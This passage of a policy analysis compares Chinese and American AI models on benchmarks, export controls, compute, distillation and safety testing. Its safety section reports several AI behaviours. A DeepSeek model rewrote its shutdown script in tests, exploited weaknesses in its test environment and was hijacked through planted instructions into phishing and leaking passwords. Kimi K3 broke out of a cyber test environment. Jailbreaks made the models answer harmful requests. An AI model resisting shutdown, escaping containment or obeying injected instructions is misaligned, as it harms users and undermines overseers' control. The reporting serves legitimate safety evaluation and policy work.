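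The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so three of the nine benchmarks (PortBench, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the only cybersecurity test) make up roughly half of the total weight. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than seven on any of the others.

CAISI says in its defence that it fixed the list of benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. The case for private tests is that developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, which can raise the score more than it improves general ability.

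Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, may be an example. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where it scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 in the V4 evaluation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, the two models differed by only about four points.

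Training for the public test would produce this pattern, but so would PortBench being harder. Some public tests also show wide gaps. When CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking using only public benchmarks, the model almost equalled GPT-5 on a general knowledge test (89.3% to 89.8%), but trailed it on SWE-Bench Verified (56% to 63%) and by more in cybersecurity. The weakness on long practical tasks therefore seems real. The eight-month figure is less certain, because a different mix of tests would change it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning and put the model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

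### Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and the frontier since July

Kimi K3 prompted the most prominent claims that China had caught up. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then 37 and seven days old. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

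Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably Moonshot's Kimi K3 did real work. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

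In scaling01's view, the Artificial Analysis index has a similar bias because agent work and short coding tasks made up 58% of it and it did not account for each benchmark's difficulty. It measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

At the end of July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations still estimated in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was six to eight months behind. He relied partly on the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 significantly worse than the best American models at cybersecurity. Four to six months is the most defensible estimate of K3's general lag because it rests on the broadest set of tests. An estimate of "weeks" fits coding and office work, where K3 was strongest.

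The gap then widened as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released stronger models in September and October, while Chinese companies mostly released smaller, cheaper ones. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes two quiet months in which people began to ask whether Chinese AI was finished.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page ranks it fourth, with a score of 55. 佘, citing the firm, wrote that the gap between the best open and closed models on that index would fall from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights.

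By early December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But the article reports a score of only 46 or 47 for K3.1 Pro, lower than the earlier one. A finished model doesn't get worse, so either Artificial Analysis had changed its tests or the two scores come from different settings of the model. Some of the apparent American gain may therefore be due to differences in scoring. On another index the article cites, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an unnamed closed American model after 93 days.

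Because of these swings, an estimate of the gap will be low the week after a Chinese release and high after a run of American releases. Predictions for the coming months lean towards a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### What the lag means for risk

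For open-weight models, the lag provides a period of warning. After a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model, software companies can fix weaknesses and governments can prepare before an open-weight model has the same ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the warning period between Mythos 5 and an open model with similar results was between four and five months.

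In July, McGuire had said that the risks could start to become significant once open models reached Mythos's level. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at these attacks as the preview that Anthropic launched in April, an open model reached that level after about seven months. That is sooner than the 11 months scaling01 forecast for general ability, though three tests in one field can't show that the forecast was wrong. The difference suggests that planners should use the lag for the particular ability they fear. CAISI also found different lags for GLM-5.2, whose cyber skills matched those of a model four months older and whose overall ability matched that of one six months older.

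Being able to download a model does not necessarily mean being able to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and McGuire notes that K3, which is the same size, needs advanced chips in a data centre. This makes misuse harder for a lone amateur but would not stop a well-funded criminal group or a government. The delay is also temporary, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

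All these estimates count from the dates models became public, so they leave out stronger models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and counting from that date would add six weeks to any lag behind it. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could hide another month of their lead, and suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't compare them with the American ones.

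Secrecy lengthens the American lead but shortens the warning period. If an American company keeps a model secret for four months and an open model matches it two months after the public learns of it, the company has a six-month lead, but everyone else has only two months to prepare. A company can avoid shortening the warning period by announcing a dangerous ability when it finds it, even if it never releases the model.

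## Chips, export controls and what they have changed

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back China's AI by limiting its supply of compute. After four years, Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models trail the best American models by months. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because some restricted chips still reached China, the rules kept changing, and no one can observe how China would have done if it could buy chips freely.

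### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its rules on AI chips rely on a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, scores about 15,800. Exporting a chip above a set score to China requires a licence, which BIS can refuse. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer can't freely supply a Chinese designer.

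Washington also restricts exports of chipmaking tools, to stop China from making substitutes for the chips it can't buy. The most important tools are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Without the best ones, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030.

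AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which moves data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly as the model writes an answer, so memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. The US restricts sales of HBM to China, and Epoch considers HBM the main constraint on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

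For years, the export controls let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. A company in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia without importing it.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on one of its chips and sold it to China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has low processing power but fast memory, so it is better at running models for users than at training them. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

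In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. It also stopped sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence.

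Beijing itself has held back many of those purchases. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000.

BIS issued an interim final rule restricting rented compute on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments of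 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also now need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

The rules may well change again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the administration is divided over chip sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path more likely than either strict enforcement or trading controls for concessions.

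### Who has the compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated processing power. China's share depends on whether analysts count the chips in the country, the chips Chinese companies own or the chips Chinese companies use.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, and including it would raise Chinese companies' share to about 7.5%.

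Remote use is the hardest to measure, because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that remote access supplied up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power. If China has about two million H100-equivalents at home, as Epoch's smuggling estimate implies, a quarter of the total would be about 670,000 abroad, the bottom of that range.

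Estimates of the overall American advantage are closer together. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

China's own factories won't close that gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the figure is only 6%. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites a lower estimate of 1–2%, which compares Huawei with all American production.

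Much of Huawei's 2026 output also depends on supplies that may not last. In Epoch's breakdown, only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### What a seven-to-one ratio means

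A country with a seventh of the compute can still train a frontier model. Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents and the US has 14 million, and that each chip not used for training can serve 50 people at once. The figure of 50 is illustrative, but it doesn't affect the ratios.

| | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| **Training run on 100,000 chips: share of national compute** | 5% | 0.7% |
| People the remaining chips can serve | 95 million | 695 million |
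| **Training run on 1 million chips: share of national compute** | 50% | 7% |
| People the remaining chips can serve | 50 million | 650 million |

China has easily enough compute for the smaller run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses real clusters to make the same point, that China had access to enough chips to match a leading American run of about 100,000, despite a large overall disadvantage. The disadvantage matters more for serving users, because twice as many users need about twice as many chips. The larger run would take half of China's compute and widen the American advantage in serving from about seven to one to 13 to one. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make even training difficult for China.

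The example treats each country's chips as one pool, but competing companies own them. Chinese developers would have to share chips to carry out the larger run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, according to Epoch.

Moonshot was short of computing power to serve its users in July 2026, after releasing Kimi K3. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the company charged $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. A high price is one way to ration scarce chips, but K3 would be expensive to run anyway because of its size.

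The capacity to run AI models will matter more as AI does more work. Parrack argues that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Chip controls may therefore limit the scale at which China uses AI long before they stop it from building a particular model. That makes them a weak defence against misuse of open-weight models, because a developer needs to train a dangerous model only once.

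### Ways round the shortage

Chinese developers have saved compute through better methods. One reduces the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones to decide which matter. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the model would normally compare the last token with nearly 100,000 others. If it first picks out the 10,000 most relevant, it does about a tenth of the work. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said that Chinese labs had achieved a reduction of about this size.

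Another method is quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights by three quarters, usually with some loss of quality. In written testimony to a congressional committee on China, Kyle Chan cites Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which the company designed for 4-bit weights. American labs work on quantization too, but Chan thinks efficiency is a much more central part of Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

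Smuggling bypasses the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the best supercomputers of early 2026. In the same two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats the difference as consistent with smuggling, but it isn't proof, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently.

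Chinese companies could mostly use data centres abroad legally until November 2026, though some deals broke the rules. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. The new rule covers compute provided to or for Chinese companies, so it doesn't appear to stop a foreign cloud company from running a downloaded Chinese model for its own customers. Because Moonshot published K3's weights, other companies can run the model on chips that Moonshot itself lacked.

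### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said the companies had bought subscriptions in bulk, trained on the models' answers and extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

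The agencies also said that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. That figure was always a poor guide to the cost of the model, because it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and failed experiments.

A developer who queries a strong model hundreds of thousands or millions of times gets worked examples that would otherwise require expert labour or long trial and error. McGuire, who supports strict controls, says this replaces only part of the training process. The developer still needs chips to train on the answers and to serve the finished model, so McGuire wants Washington to respond by cutting off compute.

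He cites K3's tendency to call itself Claude, and the similarity of its language to that of Anthropic's Fable, as signs of distillation. These suggest that K3 learned from text Claude wrote, but Claude's answers are common on the web, so the resemblance can't show how much of that text Moonshot collected deliberately or how much the text improved K3. Anthropic, one of the accusers, also sells competing products. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the charge in July to argue for tighter export controls.

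Burke and other analysts in Osmonbekov's article credit efficiency for much of China's progress. Their case is convincing for computing methods, since an American model's answers don't show how to make attention use less compute. It is less convincing for skills such as coding, where the answers make good training material. Distillation probably happened on a large scale, but nobody has published a measurement of how many months it saved.

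### Have the controls worked?

The case for controls is that they preserve an American lead, which developers could use to take more care. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since at the production rate Epoch estimates for 2026, Huawei would need more than three years to match the computing power of three million H200s. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, calculates that Chinese labs using chips of this generation could match American training supercomputers at 50% higher cost.

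Critics reply that export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, push Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, and damage the relations that any safety agreement would depend on.

The capability gap doesn't show whether the controls worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The controls may have achieved little, or China might have caught up if they hadn't existed. The best-known evidence that they failed is also ambiguous. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how DeepSeek's R1 model overturned assumptions about the competition in January 2025, but DeepSeek had built R1 on a model trained with H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Controls take years to have their full effect because companies keep using the chips they already own.

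Indirect evidence shows that China is short of good chips. Smugglers take legal risks and buyers pay them, which would make little sense if China had enough. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to compute. But export controls aren't the only cause. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch, so they would have bought fewer chips than the US firms even without controls. Beijing had also not yet approved the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which equal about eight months of Huawei's output.

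Beijing's reluctance also weakens the claim that American sales would keep China dependent. Beijing is already protecting its own chipmakers by holding back legal imports, and the Institute for Progress expects H200 sales to do little to slow their development. Some evidence does support the claim. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, and each such project gives engineers practice with Chinese hardware. For now, the software for these chips is a serious handicap. Epoch AI describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and developers who can get Western chips still prefer them for training.

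The benefits of export controls may come before their drawbacks. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei's main hope of catching up is its first AI chip with vertically stacked processors, which is due in 2030. If AI becomes most dangerous before then, controls will have limited China's compute when it mattered most. If the danger comes later, China's chip industry may no longer need American technology, and the US could no longer use access to that technology to put pressure on China.

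American companies can copy the efficiency methods that Chinese developers publish and apply them to far more chips, which could preserve the American lead. But a method that halves the compute needed for a given ability also lets more people afford that ability, including those who would misuse it. Price competition would have encouraged some of this efficiency research even without export controls.

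The September agreement on a channel for serious AI incidents shows that export controls don't prevent every deal with China, but it is unknown whether Beijing would have accepted more without them.

The November rule may provide the best evidence so far of how much the controls matter, because it could remove up to a quarter of Chinese companies' compute on a known date. If the controls matter as much as their supporters believe, Chinese developers should raise prices or limit access within months of the February deadline, and their later models should fall further behind American ones. The rule's effect will be harder to isolate if American companies cut off distillation at the same time, because doing so could also widen the gap.

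## What safety tests of Chinese models have found

Export controls do little to prevent misuse of a model that people can already download. The danger from Chinese open-weight models depends more on what the models can help people do. Testers in Britain, the United States and China have measured this, and they know most about cyberattacks and much less about biology and loss of control.

### Ability and refusal

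A safety test can measure how much harm a model can help with, or how readily it refuses to help. Testers measuring ability have to get past any refusals, because a model that declines a task may still be capable of it. They measure refusal by sending harmful requests, often with a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training), and counting how many the model answers. A very capable model that refuses reliably may be safer for a company to offer than a mediocre one that will help anyone.

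Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for abuse, and users can often easily undo the training that taught the model to refuse, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Refusals therefore stop casual abusers more than determined ones, so for an open-weight model, test results on ability matter more than those on refusal.

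### Cyberattacks

UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. In the main test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

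K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.

An attacker may not need a reliable model if attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on this network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made seven attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

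K3 was further behind on a test of whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Irregular, a private testing firm, found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but K3 had no confirmed successes on the firm's hardest set of problems.

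Those results were out of date within months. On 8 December, AISI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on new networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, and Mythos 5 nearly did.

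These numbers can't show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker, because two models that each had a 25% chance of success would get different numbers of successes in ten runs about four times out of five. Neither model completed the attack on AISI's hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. The best American models were therefore still ahead, but people could now download models that were much better at cyberattacks than those available in July. Martin cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that in 2027 open-weight models will probably match the best closed models of late 2026.

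The danger a Chinese release adds depends on what people could already download. In CAISI's late 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and 40% on two cybersecurity benchmarks, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, scored 42.2% and 49.5%. On this evidence, K2 Thinking gave attackers little that they couldn't already get from an American model. K3.1 Pro clearly added to the danger, because it was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level in AISI's tests.

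### How well the safeguards hold

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' passwords. Criminals can strip refusals out of a model after its release. Better training against hijacking would still protect people then, because the victim is usually an honest user who has no reason to remove the model's safeguards.

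Chinese testers found related weaknesses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research body, reported that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model tripled when testers tried to provoke them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT also rated the coding safety of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Most of CAICT's reported results don't identify the model, so they are more useful to regulators than to a company choosing one.

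Chinese models' refusals of cyberattack tasks remained weak in 2026. V4 Pro sometimes refused, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. K3 attempted the British and American tests despite its safeguards, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. These tests can't show whether American models refuse more, because the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure ability.

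Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one model's safeguards in more detail. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Brian Tse, an early advocate of coordination with China, co-wrote the report. DeepSeek commissioned the tests, which compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

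The August version was much safer than the April one, but when testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails, which are protections that work alongside the model, improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points. With them, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. However, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these guardrails, so the better scores apply only where a provider has installed them.

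Concordia also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, because one-off tests reveal little about trends. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, said in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

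Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In its August update, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". An index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't weakened. A severalfold rise also doesn't mean that harm is several times as likely.

### Biology and chemistry

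Chinese models have scored above human averages on some biology tests. DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. The figures come from a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro also beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks. The model might help a user work out why a laboratory experiment failed or interpret DNA and protein sequences, skills useful in both medicine and weapons work. It also had extensive chemistry knowledge, but it did not match the best models in the comparison on advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

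These tests mostly measure knowledge. A person making a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's score doesn't measure how much further a novice would get with its help. The results do suggest that lack of knowledge is becoming a weaker barrier. Since V4 Pro is not the strongest open-weight model, keeping it off the market would only slightly reduce the help available to a novice.

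The guardrails made the biggest difference in biology, where they improved V4 Pro's resistance to attack by 47 points. This is encouraging for providers who install them, but a user who runs the model without them also removes more protection in biology than in any other area Concordia tested.

### Loss of control

Chinese testers provide much of the evidence on loss of control. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek focused on performance, cost, security and censorship, and its work on Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks.

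Concordia AI tested whether V4 Pro would interfere with its own shutdown. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. For now, it seems to lack the skills to sustain the resistance it sometimes shows in tests if it were outside them.

The 40% rate is hard to interpret because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. This might have led it to behave better than usual or to treat the shutdown as a puzzle with no real consequences, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Concordia also saw V4 Pro look up answers and exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems normally, although few of these attempts gave it an exact shortcut.

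In August 2026 an American security firm, Frontier Security, said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes similar breaches by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so containment failures are not unique to Chinese models. They also don't show that a model has escape as a goal, since a system told to break into computers may overstep the test's limits simply by pursuing that task.

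The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has the broadest programme of such tests. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that should halt a model's development or release. In its 2025 assessment, no recent frontier model crossed a red line. The February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas:

- cyberattacks
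- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication

It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behaviour goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. A developer who tests only the original model could miss this. The February edition came out before Kimi K3 and V4 Pro, so its results are not evidence that those models are safe.

### Who does the testing, and when

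American, British and Chinese testers broadly agree about DeepSeek. All of them found its models less capable than the best models, and both CAISI and Concordia found that jailbreaks made them much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The testers used different versions and methods, so their scores are not directly comparable. But their agreement is fairly strong evidence because they have different interests.

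CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, presented CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek paid Concordia, though Concordia says it agreed the fee in advance and gave the company no say over the findings. Concordia also works with Z.ai, another developer whose models it tests, and staff from both organisations contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). These ties give Concordia better access to Chinese developers but also a reason to avoid offending them.

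The two countries disagree most about political content. CAISI counted it as a flaw that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. ChinAI reports that CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of R1's reasoning and called it a new security risk. Censorship can therefore raise a model's overall "safety" score in one country and lower it in the other. Neither finding is much evidence about catastrophic risk, so results for particular dangers are more useful than overall scores.

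Timing limits what testing can achieve. The British and American results on K3 came out a few days before the planned release of its weights, when Moonshot could still have delayed it. AISI's results on K3.1 Pro appeared in December, after Moonshot had published the weights and could no longer withdraw the model. Concordia published its report on the August version of V4 Pro in late November. According to Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor cited by ChinAI, China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. CAICT instead invites companies to register for its tests.

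Models can also change after testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly put the same 542 biology questions to models from ten developers in October and November. Most gave steady results, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. A downloaded model stays the same unless its user alters it, but further training or better tools could make it more dangerous than the tested version. AISI says its methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly because it didn't try to get their best performance.

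None of these tests measures how people use the models. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but download counts don't separate criminals from legitimate users such as students and hospitals.

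## How Chinese AI is being used at home, abroad and by the military

By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) takes the figure from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state-run body that surveys internet use. There were 602 million users six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), and about 250 million at the end of 2024.

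Most users of generative AI in China use it for everyday tasks. CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026) reports that 76% of users ask it questions, 48% use it to work on images or video, and about a third use it to prepare work summaries, minutes or slides.

### AI Plus

The Chinese government wants AI used in far more workplaces and public services. Its main policy for this is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The policy's target is for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

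The target doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) interprets it as the share of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing that have put agents into their workflows. That would be very ambitious, since just over 30% of larger manufacturers were using any AI in June 2026, according to CCTV News. The target could be easy to meet if a new phone with a built-in assistant counts.

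Local officials also have a reason to report high counts. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists innovation output among the four things on which superiors judge local leaders.

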